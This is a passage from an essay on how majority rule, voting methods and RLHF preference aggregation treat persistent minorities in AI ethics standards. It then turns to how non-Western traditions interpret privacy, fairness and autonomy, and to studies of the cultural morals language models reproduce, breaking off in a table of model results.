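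If a 40% minority is outvoted on one question, it has little to complain about, because one side had to lose. But the same people could also lose on whether chatbots may imitate the dead, whether care homes may film their residents, and seven more questions like these. They would then get none of the ten decisions despite being 40% of the population. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the extreme case, in which a fixed bloc of 51% decides every question and the other 49% can at most break ties.

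### People who always lose

How evenly majority rule treats people depends on whether their opinions on different questions are correlated. For example, two populations might both split 60 to 40 on each of ten questions. In the first, each person's answers are independent of one another, so the average person is outvoted four times and only about one in 10,000 is outvoted all ten times (0.4¹⁰). In the second, the same 40% are outvoted every time and the other 60% never are, although the average is still four.

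One well-known defence of majority rule works only for the population without blocs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains that if each person is equally likely to favour either of two options, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting what they want over the long run. The defence depends on people not knowing how often they will be in the minority, but members of a permanent 40% minority do know.

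A persistent minority is a group that loses on question after question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of indigenous peoples living within developed societies, and distinguishes the problem from majority tyranny, in which a majority uses its power to wrong other people. A persistent minority can suffer even under a majority that means well, because the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. Suppose a religious community regards AI imitations of the dead as desecration, while the majority finds them comforting. The majority might offer them free to every bereaved family and mean it as a kindness.

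According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a vote has authority because it publicly treats people as equals. On his view, a group that always loses can see that its basic interests count for less, so the vote has less authority over it. If he is right, the argument that measured consensus makes a standard legitimate is weakest for groups that are always outvoted, who most need persuading.

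Nobody knows how common persistent minorities are on AI ethics, because pollsters usually publish only the totals for each question, which don't show whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Since most disagreement is within countries, these minorities may be religious or occupational groups that don't appear in national figures. Researchers could look for them by following each respondent's answers across the whole questionnaire.

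The fear of majority tyranny is older than opinion polling. In *Democracy in America* (1835), Tocqueville asked where a wronged person in the United States could turn for help. He argued that the majority made up public opinion, controlled the legislature and the executive, and sat as the jury. He wrote that there was "no sure barrier" against abuses, though he did not say they were frequent at the time.

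In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill extended the worry to social pressure that isn't backed by law. Society can impose its opinions through custom and disapproval, and Mill thought this could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". A voluntary standard also leaves people few means of escape once every manufacturer follows it.

### Which majority

So far "the majority" has meant more than half of a single population. International standards involve many populations, and the majority can change with the method of counting. Take three countries voting on one rule:

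| Country | Adults | In favour | Number in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | 60% | 600 million |
| B | 100 million | 20% | 20 million |
| C | 100 million | 20% | 20 million |
| Total | 1,200 million | 53% | 640 million |

The rule passes with 53% if everyone's vote is counted equally. If each country casts one vote for its majority's position, the rule fails two to one. If an analyst averages the three national percentages, as some reports of international surveys do, support is 33%.

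All three calculations are correct, and each involves a moral choice. A head count gives every person the same weight, but if 61% of A's adults favour a rule, it passes even when everyone in B and C opposes it. A vote by country protects B and C, but gives each of their residents ten times the weight of a resident of A. It also disregards the 400 million opponents in A, who outnumber everyone in B and C combined, because A's single vote counts in favour.

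Voting in stages can even let a minority decide. Mill noted in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a bare majority of representatives, each elected by a bare majority, may represent little more than a quarter of the voters. The same arithmetic applies to countries with equal populations. If 51% of the countries favour a rule, and 51% of the people in each of those countries agree, the rule is guaranteed the support of only 26% of all the people. Requiring two-thirds of countries to agree, as in an ISO ballot, raises that figure only to 34%.

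Still, unequal weights can serve equality. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that being numerous is itself a form of power, so a formally equal vote can leave members of a persistent minority with less power than everyone else. Equality in practice therefore sometimes requires arrangements such as federalism, which break the rule of one person, one equal vote. This argument would justify extra weight for B and C if A regularly outvoted them, but a border alone wouldn't justify it.

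Cleaning the data can also change who the majority is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two collections of people's judgements about AI. Removing the people whose answers were most inconsistent flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. There are good reasons to discount careless answers, but a committee that relied on such data would need to know who had been removed.

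### Strength of feeling, cycles and Arrow's theorem

A vote also doesn't measure how much people care. In the tutoring example, most of the 60% may only mildly prefer that the program tell parents, while some of the 40% may be thinking of pupils whose parents would throw them out. Suppose the rule is worth 1 point to each of 60 people and −3 points to each of the other 40. It wins by 60 votes to 40, but its total effect is 60 − 120 = −60.

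*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI, explains why simple comparisons can't detect how strongly people care. People's choices between two options split evenly if nobody cares which wins, but also if half the population passionately wants one and half the other. Asking each person for two comparisons, or recording how long they take to answer, can recover some of the missing information under suitable conditions.

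Once people know that strong feelings count for more, however, they have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) studies one method that removes this incentive by recording only which side each person takes on each question. That makes the vote hard to manipulate, but it again ignores how strongly people feel.

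With three or more options there may be no majority choice at all, as Condorcet, who also wrote the jury theorem, discovered. Suppose a committee is choosing between three rules on companion chatbots for teenagers: a ban, a requirement for parental consent, and a warning label. The public consists of three equal groups:

- Cautious people rank the ban first, then consent, then the label.
- Supporters of parents' authority rank consent first, then the label, then the ban.
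- Supporters of teenagers' independence rank the label first, then the ban, then consent, because they would rather have no chatbots than let parents decide who gets one.

Two of the three groups prefer the ban to consent, two prefer consent to the label, and two prefer the label to the ban. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the chair puts two of the options to a vote, then puts the winner against the third. The third option will always win. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the rule, and can truthfully announce that two-thirds of the public preferred it in the final vote.

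An AI model can respond to a cycle by varying its behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose at random with carefully set odds, here one-third for each option. That may suit a chatbot that gives many different answers, but few people would accept a safety standard that a committee chose at random.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. He considered methods that combine people's rankings of at least three options into one consistent collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. He also required that a method rank X above Y whenever everyone prefers X to Y, and that its order of X and Y depend only on how people rank those two. The only methods that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

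Arrow's theorem does not show that every voting system is equally bad or that public opinion is meaningless. With only two options, majority rule meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem also concerns rankings, so methods that use how strongly people feel fall outside it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that the formal conditions don't transfer directly to AI training, but concludes more loosely that no way of combining different preferences is neutral. That conclusion is sound, though the three-country example supports it more directly than Arrow's theorem does.

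### Hidden voting rules in AI training

AI developers already turn many people's preferences into one pattern of behaviour, and their methods give an early view of what can happen to minorities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. The developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

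This procedure usually treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a correct score. When they disagree about values, it amounts to a vote, and Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule. The standard reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is

*P*(*y* over *z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

where *r* is an answer's score. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, training ranks answers by their Borda count, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers end up with this rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

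Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Average (Borda) | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% | 0 |

Borda picks B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which 40% of annotators rank last. Pooling ratings can therefore protect a minority. But developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the percentages. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts only pairwise wins, so the majority's favourite, A, beats the compromise, B. Few people outside the company will hear about this step in preparing the data.

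B won only because C was among the answers. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, but without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and the minority annotators lose their compromise. Near-copies of an answer can also shift the scores, and language models produce many of them.

The final stage of training can magnify a small majority. In the idealised formula that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained model's probability of producing an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. Take two answers that the untrained model gives equally often, and that annotators prefer 60 to 40:

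1. The difference in scores is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.
2. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time.
3. With β = 5, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the figure is 88%.
4. With β = 10, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the figure is 98%.

This narrowing, known as preference collapse, follows the same pattern as the tutoring rule, with 60% becoming almost 100%. The same survey reports a proof that training can go against even a unanimous preference. When a reward model has to score all answers from a limited set of features, it can score one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

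Some minority views are lost before training begins. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, criticise filtering out examples on which annotators disagree, because this teaches a model to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a related problem, that annotators often consider several answers acceptable, but training still reduces them to one target. If four people would accept either of two answers and a fifth would accept only the second, a forced choice may record a majority for the first, although the second would have satisfied everyone.

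The usual tests can then miss the damage, because a model can score well on average while consistently failing one community. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the difficulty and dealt with it suitably. This was a small pilot with prompts chosen to be hard, so the figure shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

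Developers could avoid some of these votes by training models to adapt to each user, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends. If 60% of users like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, both groups can have what they want. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may reinforce what people already believe. It also can't settle questions where one person's choice affects another, such as how much room a driverless car should leave a cyclist. Developers could instead write principles for the model, in a so-called constitution, but someone must still combine people's views about those principles.

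### A majority in every group

On questions that people have to settle together, a committee could protect minorities directly by adopting a rule only if most people in every group favour it. Suppose a large group makes up 90% of the population and a small group 10%. If 70% of the large group and 45% of the small group support a rule, overall support is 67.5%, but the rule fails because less than half of the small group supports it.

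The drawback is that opponents in the small group, who are only 5.5% of the population, have vetoed what two-thirds wanted. Mill observed that when a candidate needs the support of every section of a party, the most stubborn section can force its choice on the rest, and that such holdouts are more likely to be defending their own interest than the public's. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the general trade-off: as a procedure gets closer to unanimity, each person runs less risk of bearing costs that others impose, but everyone spends more time bargaining.

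Blocking a rule is not neutral, because it leaves existing practice in place, which may suit the group with the veto. *When Should the Majority Rule?* accepts that democracy needs limits on majorities but argues for keeping them few, since special protection for powerful minorities can distort political competition. The few companies that build the largest AI models are a very small minority with a great deal of power. If a committee counted them as a protected group, they could veto rules about their own products.

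### The worst-off group

A committee could instead choose whichever rule gives the least satisfied group the most satisfaction, an approach called max-min. Suppose the same two groups rate three draft rules from 0 to 10:

| Draft rule | Large group (90%) | Small group (10%) | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Z | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The average selects rule X, and max-min selects rule Z. Nobody has a veto, because the committee always adopts a rule. But compared with Y, Z raises the small group's rating by 0.1 and lowers the large group's by 1.9, which seems a poor trade-off.

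Philosophers have argued over this kind of choice for decades. Rawls held that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would give priority to the least advantaged, at least when designing its basic institutions. The economist John Harsanyi, as Neuman recounts, started from a similar idea but concluded that someone who had an equal chance of being any member of the population and wanted the best expected result would go by the average and choose X.

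Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a middle course of maximising total satisfaction while limiting the harm to any person or group. If no group's rating may fall below 4, the committee rejects X and chooses Y. Max-min is the special case in which this floor is set as high as the available options allow. Someone still has to set the floor and decide whether one group's 5 means the same as another's, and groups that understand the method will be tempted to understate their satisfaction.

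### Proportional shares

A persistent minority objects to losing a whole series of decisions, so another remedy is to divide the decisions in proportion to each group's size. A united 40% would decide four questions out of ten. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives an everyday example of the problem, in which friends vote each week on where to go and a simple majority picks the same pizza place every time.

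One method that Chandak and colleagues analyse builds on the work of the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén. Each decision costs 1 unit, which its supporters share, and the winner is the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest running total per person. With blocs of 60 and 40 people, it works like this:

1. A win would cost each majority member 1/60, or 0.017, and each minority member 1/40, or 0.025. The majority wins.
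2. Another win would bring the majority's total to 0.033 each, against 0.025 for the minority. The minority wins.
3. The majority would again reach 0.033, and the minority 0.05. The majority wins.
4. Either side would now reach 0.05. They tie, so one side wins this question and the other side wins the fifth.

After five questions the score is 3 to 2, and after ten it is 6 to 4. Giving people more weight each time they lose is less reliable. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) shows that such methods fail even a minimal test of proportionality if they are based only on past losses.

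The committee doesn't have to name the groups in advance, because the guarantee covers any set of people who agree. If a fraction α of the voters agree among themselves on a fraction β of the questions, they are due at least α × β of all the decisions, rounded down. A 40% group that agrees on half of ten questions is due two decisions. Phragmén's method satisfies a version of the guarantee in which a decision counts towards the group's share if even one member approves of it, so some members may get much less. A 5% group that agrees on all ten questions would be due half a decision, which rounds down to zero.

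Chandak and colleagues also tried proportional voting on the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate model to predict the choices of each country's respondents, then used proportional methods to combine the models' votes on new dilemmas. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of responses from every country. When the countries' preferences differed enough to matter, the proportional methods spread satisfaction much more fairly than the single model did.

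These methods suit a long series of similar decisions better than the clauses of a standard. A minority could win four clauses about documentation format and lose six about surveillance. Clauses also have to fit together, and a standard that protected pupils' secrets in one clause and required tutors to report them in the next would contradict itself. Each clause would also still be a 100–0 decision, so the 60% would have to live under four rules that most people oppose.

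### Support across opinion groups

A committee can also look for proposals that different groups already support. Polis is an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements. Its software groups people who vote alike, and organisers can search for "bridging" statements with support in every group. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores a statement by the lower of two groups' levels of agreement, min(*p*A, *p*B), and notes that Polis uses the product, *p*A × *p*B.

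Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has 20%. One statement has the support of 95% of A and 20% of B, which is 80% overall. A second has the support of 65% of A and 60% of B, which is 64% overall. A simple count ranks the first statement higher, but the second has the higher bridging score, whether the score is the minimum of the two groups' support (0.60 to 0.20) or the product (0.39 to 0.19). The two formulas can disagree. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other beats one with 60% in both on the product (0.45 to 0.36) but loses on the minimum (0.50 to 0.60).

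*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the minimum agreement across several groups to write policies on AI. The organisers select the responses for which this minimum is highest, and the language model GPT-4 turns them into policy clauses. Each clause then gets a justification score, which multiplies how strongly a response supports the clause's wording by that response's bridging agreement. For example, support of 0.8 and bridging agreement of 0.6 give a score of 0.48. Bridging agreement comes from the public, but the support figure is a judgement about language, so people would still need to see the finished clause and vote on it.

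*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that, across four Polis datasets, more ambiguous statements bridged no better than clear ones, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against the idea that vague statements bridge best because each side can read its own view into them. The result is encouraging for anyone drafting a standard, although a technical clause is harder to keep clear than a short statement on a website.

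Choosing the groups is the larger difficulty, and it also affects max-min and the requirement for a majority in every group. For example, 60 of 100 people might favour a rule. Sorting all 100 by country could give two groups of 50 with 60% support in each, and the rule would seem to unite everyone. Sorting the same people by religion could give a group of 60 with 90% support and a group of 40 with 15%, and it would look as if one religion were imposing its view on another. Polis finds the groups in the votes instead of using chosen labels, but it found only two main groups in these four datasets. If 60% of a group of 200 people agree with a statement, 20 deaf members could all be among those who don't, and the score would not show this.

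### Minorities that should lose

Protecting every minority would be a mistake. Tocqueville's example of a minority that can never win over the majority is an aristocracy. It can't become a majority while it keeps its exclusive privileges, and it would stop being an aristocracy if it gave them up. Few people today would want to give aristocrats a proportional share of the decisions about those privileges.

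The four protective rules apply regardless of what a minority wants. Suppose 15% of respondents think hiring software should reject applicants from a particular ethnic group. Over 20 questions, a proportional method could give them three decisions, and a majority-in-every-group rule could let them block a ban on discrimination. Neuman's point that popularity doesn't make a discriminatory policy just also applies to policies that only a minority supports.

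Under Mill's harm principle, society may use power over someone against their will only "to prevent harm to others", however many people support doing so. A religious family that wants no AI imitation of its dead is asking for control over something that mainly concerns itself, so it has a good claim even if only 1% of people share its view. An employer who wants to screen out an ethnic group is asking for power over the applicants, which is a bad claim even if 60% of people support it. Human rights law sets similar limits on both majorities and minorities.

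The test is harder to apply when both sides appeal to harm. In the tutoring example, the 60% may say that silence leaves children in danger, and the 40% may say that disclosure puts children with violent parents at risk. Evidence about what happens after a tutor discloses would help. But if the majority also decides what counts as harm, a persistent minority loses before the rule is even chosen, so a committee needs someone else to judge harm, such as a court or people with direct experience.

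Outvoting people is also different from refusing to listen to them. Mill thought that a deliberating body must "of course" overrule the minority in the end, but he saw no reason to deny the minority representatives and a hearing. In the tutoring case, a hearing might lead the committee to have the program alert a school counsellor instead of the parents, an option that a two-answer survey could not have revealed.

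## Non-Western perspectives and shared words with different meanings

More than three-quarters of the world's people live in Asia and Africa, but two-thirds of the 200 AI ethics guidelines that Corrêa and colleagues collected came from Western Europe and North America. Non-Western people have little influence over these documents, so a method that gave every person equal weight would help them.

A proportional sample of the world's population would do little for groups that are a minority in every country, such as Bahá'ís or most Indigenous peoples. New Zealand's roughly 900,000 Māori are about 17% of that country's population and about 0.01% of the world's. If the International Social Survey Programme's 42,000 respondents had been such a sample, about five would have been Māori.

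Giving large non-Western populations more weight could leave Indigenous minorities worse off. The United Nations estimates that about 70% of Indigenous people live in Asia and the Pacific, where national majorities can outvote them just as they can in Canada. People who want AI ethics to "include the non-West" may therefore be asking for more weight for large populations or for protection for the minorities those populations can outvote.

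### What 14 experts meant by the same words

Surveys help identify moral consensus only if respondents mean the same thing by the words in the questions. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries and asked each to define five common AI ethics terms (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

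The experts often gave these values meanings that guidelines leave out, though they didn't reject the values themselves. They described privacy as something a family or community holds jointly, and fairness as partly about who gets to use and shape a technology. "You can't call it fair if people cannot even access it," one said. They saw transparency as a basis for trust. One expert described farmers who ask how an AI tool predicts rain. Nobody can tell them, so they become uneasy about sharing their data, and publishing complete technical documentation would not help them.

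The study shows that some experts hold such views, but not how common the views are. The researchers identified 62 suitable people and completed 14 interviews. Three of the experts were from Bangladesh and none were from China, India, the Arab world or South America. The question also invited the experts to describe cultural differences, and without a comparison group we can't tell how distinctive their answers are. People in Texas, for example, might also have said that privacy belongs to the family. Oguine and colleagues caution that the experts don't represent their cultures.

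Philosophers and jurists have worked out in more detail what these words require, and those within a single tradition often disagree.

### Privacy

In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers, hoping for help with diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university's governing board settled the tribe's claims for $700,000 and returned the samples. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented much of this harm, because the findings were about the tribe as a whole.

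The Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor edited an influential 2016 book on Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that a people should govern data about its members, lands and knowledge. Under this principle, a company needs the community's agreement as well as each person's to use such data. Indigenous nations use this authority in different ways. The Navajo Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, while Indigenous scientists elsewhere in the United States founded the Native BioData Consortium to carry out such research under Indigenous control.

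Islamic writers have often treated privacy as other people's duty not to pry. The Quran forbids spying, and the theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, retold a story in which the caliph Umar climbs over a wall and catches a man sinning. The man admits his sin but says Umar has committed three by spying, not using the door and entering without permission. Umar lets him go. This duty applies even if the other person hasn't adjusted any privacy settings. Its limits are disputed, though. The 11th-century jurist al-Mawardi allowed officials to investigate in secret to stop a murder, and some modern governments run morality police, which many Muslims oppose.

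Ubuntu is a southern African tradition in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Sabelo Mhlambi, who has written on Ubuntu and AI, argues that it makes room for privacy, although its emphasis on relationships might suggest otherwise. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), Mhlambi holds that digital surveillance destroys privacy and with it human dignity, and that reducing people to data points cuts them off from one another.

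These disagreements make broad regional contrasts risky. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives the example of "individual privacy in Europe versus collective harmony in East Asia". But if opinions on privacy vary the way the ISSP found for job losses and driverless cars, both views have many supporters in each region.

### Fairness

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) suggests that fairness may mean equity in Western rights-based ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic jurisprudence. These labels are a reasonable start, but people within each tradition disagree about what fairness requires.

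In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is uprightness. Chinese philosophers still argue about the passage. Liu Qingping has criticised Confucian ethics for encouraging corruption by putting family first, and Guo Qiyong has defended it.

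The Confucian tradition included both loyalty to family and impartiality in public office. Confucius said a son should cover for a father who stole a sheep, but someone who agrees with him need not want hiring software that favours a manager's relatives. The imperial civil service examinations tested candidates on the Confucian classics, and from the Song dynasty onwards clerks hid candidates' names and recopied their papers so that examiners couldn't recognise the handwriting.

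The philosopher Thaddeus Metz sees a similar role for loyalty in Ubuntu. In a talk that Connor Wright summarises in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Metz argues that your long-standing communal tie with your mother is a reason to save her rather than a stranger. This argument has little bearing on whom a driverless car should spare, since the car has no such ties. It matters more for a personal assistant, which might have to decide whether to put its user's family ahead of other people.

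In an interview in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, Mhlambi connects Ubuntu with restorative justice, which aims to repair a community after a wrong. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 3% of qualified applicants in every ethnic group. The software would pass a test of equal error rates, but on a restorative view the bank would still have to put things right with the people it wrongly refused. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) defends a related approach, partly rooted in Ubuntu, that judges fairness in its context and history. Under this approach, the bank might also have to consider why one group has less property to offer as security.

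Many Muslims would consider an interest-bearing loan unjust even if the lending software made no mistakes and produced equal results between groups. But Muslim scholars disagree about which payments count as forbidden interest. In 1989 Egypt's grand mufti, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, permitted fixed returns on certain investment certificates, and many other scholars rejected the ruling. In a 2023 article on AI, the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub describes a broader division over *maslaha*, the Islamic concept of the good. Some interpretations allow a choice that maximises welfare, while others include duties that a gain in welfare can't override.

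### Autonomy

In 1997 the philosopher Ruiping Fan argued that Western and East Asian medicine follow two incompatible principles of autonomy. Under the Western principle, patients decide for themselves, while under the East Asian one the family decides together and relatives may keep a grave diagnosis from the patient. If a standard required a medical chatbot to "respect patient autonomy", whether the chatbot should tell a woman her scan results before it tells her sons could depend on which principle was applied.

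Other Confucian philosophers give individuals a larger role in moral decisions. Joseph Chan argues that Confucian ethics values moral autonomy, in which people reflect on how they should live and willingly accept those moral demands, and that this gives Confucians a reason to support civil liberties. A committee that treated family decision-making as the only Confucian position would be taking a side in a disagreement among Confucian philosophers.

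Some disagreements about autonomy concern why people matter. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Metz's description of the Kantian view, that persons have a superlative worth because they have the capacity for autonomy. Metz's Ubuntu-inspired account bases that worth on "the capacity to relate to others in a communal way". Suppose a lonely man freely chooses to use a companion chatbot, which gradually replaces his friends, and he can stop at any time. A rule that protects only choice gives no reason to object, but a rule based on Metz's account might.

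In Mhlambi's version of Ubuntu, personhood depends on how people conduct themselves within their community, so they can lose it and regain it. A government could misuse this idea to justify scoring its citizens. Metz's version is harder to misuse in this way because it is based on people's capacity for communal relationships, which they keep even when they behave badly.

Autonomy can also belong to a people, as in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which uses the word to mean self-government. A company could violate this kind of autonomy by training a model on recordings of a people's ceremonies without permission, even if it respected every individual user's choices.

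A process rule could require developers to state which meaning of autonomy they use and whom they consulted, while an outcome rule would have to specify a single meaning.

### Universalism, relativism and the middle way

Universalists hold that some moral principles apply to all people, whether or not everyone accepts them. Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to the morality of a particular society. Both can accept that societies disagree, so these differences in meaning don't rule out an ethics that is valid for everyone.

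In Coeckelbergh's account, the universalist case starts from needs and interests that all humans share and that AI threatens in similar ways everywhere. For instance, AI can make discrimination worse in every country, even though the groups that suffer it vary. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethic of human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, whose principles people of different religions and cultures could discover through dialogue.

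General principles such as dignity often don't settle practical questions. Coeckelbergh cites Rueda and colleagues, who point out that people have used dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly. Coeckelbergh also agrees with the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong that individual rights may seem less important in cultures that emphasise the community, an objection related to the dispute over whether human rights are Western.

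Relativists appeal to humility. Everyone judges from within some culture, and colonial governments often presented their own morality as universal. One of the experts in "Lost in Translation" said that applying your own ethics to a culture you know nothing about is a colonial practice.

This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't establish relativism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that some relativists contradict themselves. They claim that "right" only means "right for a given society", yet they conclude that it's wrong for one society to interfere with another, and treat that conclusion as binding on every society.

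Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, philosophers of information technology, defend an ethical pluralism in which cultures seek common ground through dialogue but keep their own practices and interpretations. Younas goes further and argues that ethical values often emerge from exchanges between cultures rather than existing beforehand. As evidence, Younas points to recurring themes such as fairness and privacy in a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles. This is weak evidence of joint creation, because institutions that merely copied one another's vocabulary would produce the same pattern.

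### A hard case

Suppose a draft standard for school chatbots requires them to answer pupils' factual questions about homosexuality accurately. In a 2019 Pew survey of 34 countries, 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality. Pew didn't ask about chatbots, but majorities in many countries would probably want them to refuse such questions.

A universalist could argue that the chatbots should answer everywhere, since a gay 15-year-old in Lagos needs reliable information as much as one in Stockholm does. This argument protects a persistent minority without depending on a poll. It therefore doesn't support basing standards on measured consensus, because a principle can be valid everywhere without being accepted everywhere. Universalists still have to explain why the majority is wrong. Appealing to dignity won't be enough, because people who favour the restriction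 may say that they are protecting children's dignity. Evidence about what happens to pupils who can't get reliable answers would be more persuasive.

A relativist could let the chatbots answer in Sweden and refuse in Nigeria. But gay Nigerians are part of Nigerian society too, and relativism alone doesn't explain why the majority's opinion should count as that society's morality. It can also be hard to say which values are local. British colonial authorities introduced laws against homosexual acts in much of their empire, including Nigeria and India. India's Supreme Court decriminalised consensual same-sex relations between adults only in 2018. Before then, a standard that followed Indian law to respect local values would have followed a rule the British wrote. Coeckelbergh warns more generally against using cultural differences as an excuse.

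Pluralists would start with dialogue, which might narrow the disagreement. Parents who want the chatbot to refuse might still agree that it must not give false medical information or report a pupil to the police. But the chatbot must either answer the pupil's question or refuse, so the parties can't each keep their own interpretation. Gay people also can't safely join the dialogue in a country that imprisons people for homosexual acts.

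To settle the case, pluralists have to decide whether access to this information is a value that all cultures must respect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that every society should secure for its members, though each may do so in its own way. Her list includes protection from discrimination based on sexual orientation, so she would probably agree with the universalist on this question.

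Coeckelbergh also considers a bargain, modeled on the ideas of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which governments accept minimal rules for AI to survive and have peace. Such a bargain would probably leave out school chatbots, because governments can keep the peace without agreeing on them.

### Whose morals language models reproduce

Language models already answer moral questions in many countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether the answers change to match the views of the people who speak each language. They asked gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to rate how justifiable 13 things are on a scale from 1 to 10, using the languages of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They asked each question ten times per language and compared the average ratings with people's answers in those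 surveys.

The model's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers varied much less than people's did and clustered around the levels typical of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies.

Some of the results don't fit the description "Western bias," however. The model condemned tax cheating and fare dodging more strongly than people did almost everywhere. It was also generally more tolerant of political violence than the public, which rejects such violence in most countries.

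A model's estimates of what other people believe can also be wrong, regardless of the answers it gives for itself. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) compared survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries with models' estimates for the average person in each country. The survey measured six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

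Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and Australia care about morality, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Using local languages didn't remove the pattern in a follow-up with 4,666 people in nine countries. Zewail and her colleagues recruited the study's main sample online, so some of the gap may come from unrepresentative respondents. However, they adjusted for age and sex and found a similar pattern in a separate dataset covering 63 countries.

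Newer models do better when researchers name the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used answers from the World Values Survey to place 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. They asked four recent models the same questions and measured how far the models' answers were from each country's latest position. They also compared the models' answers with earlier surveys of the same countries, and the last column gives the average age of the closest match.

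| Model | Error with no country named | Error with the country named | Years behind the latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 |

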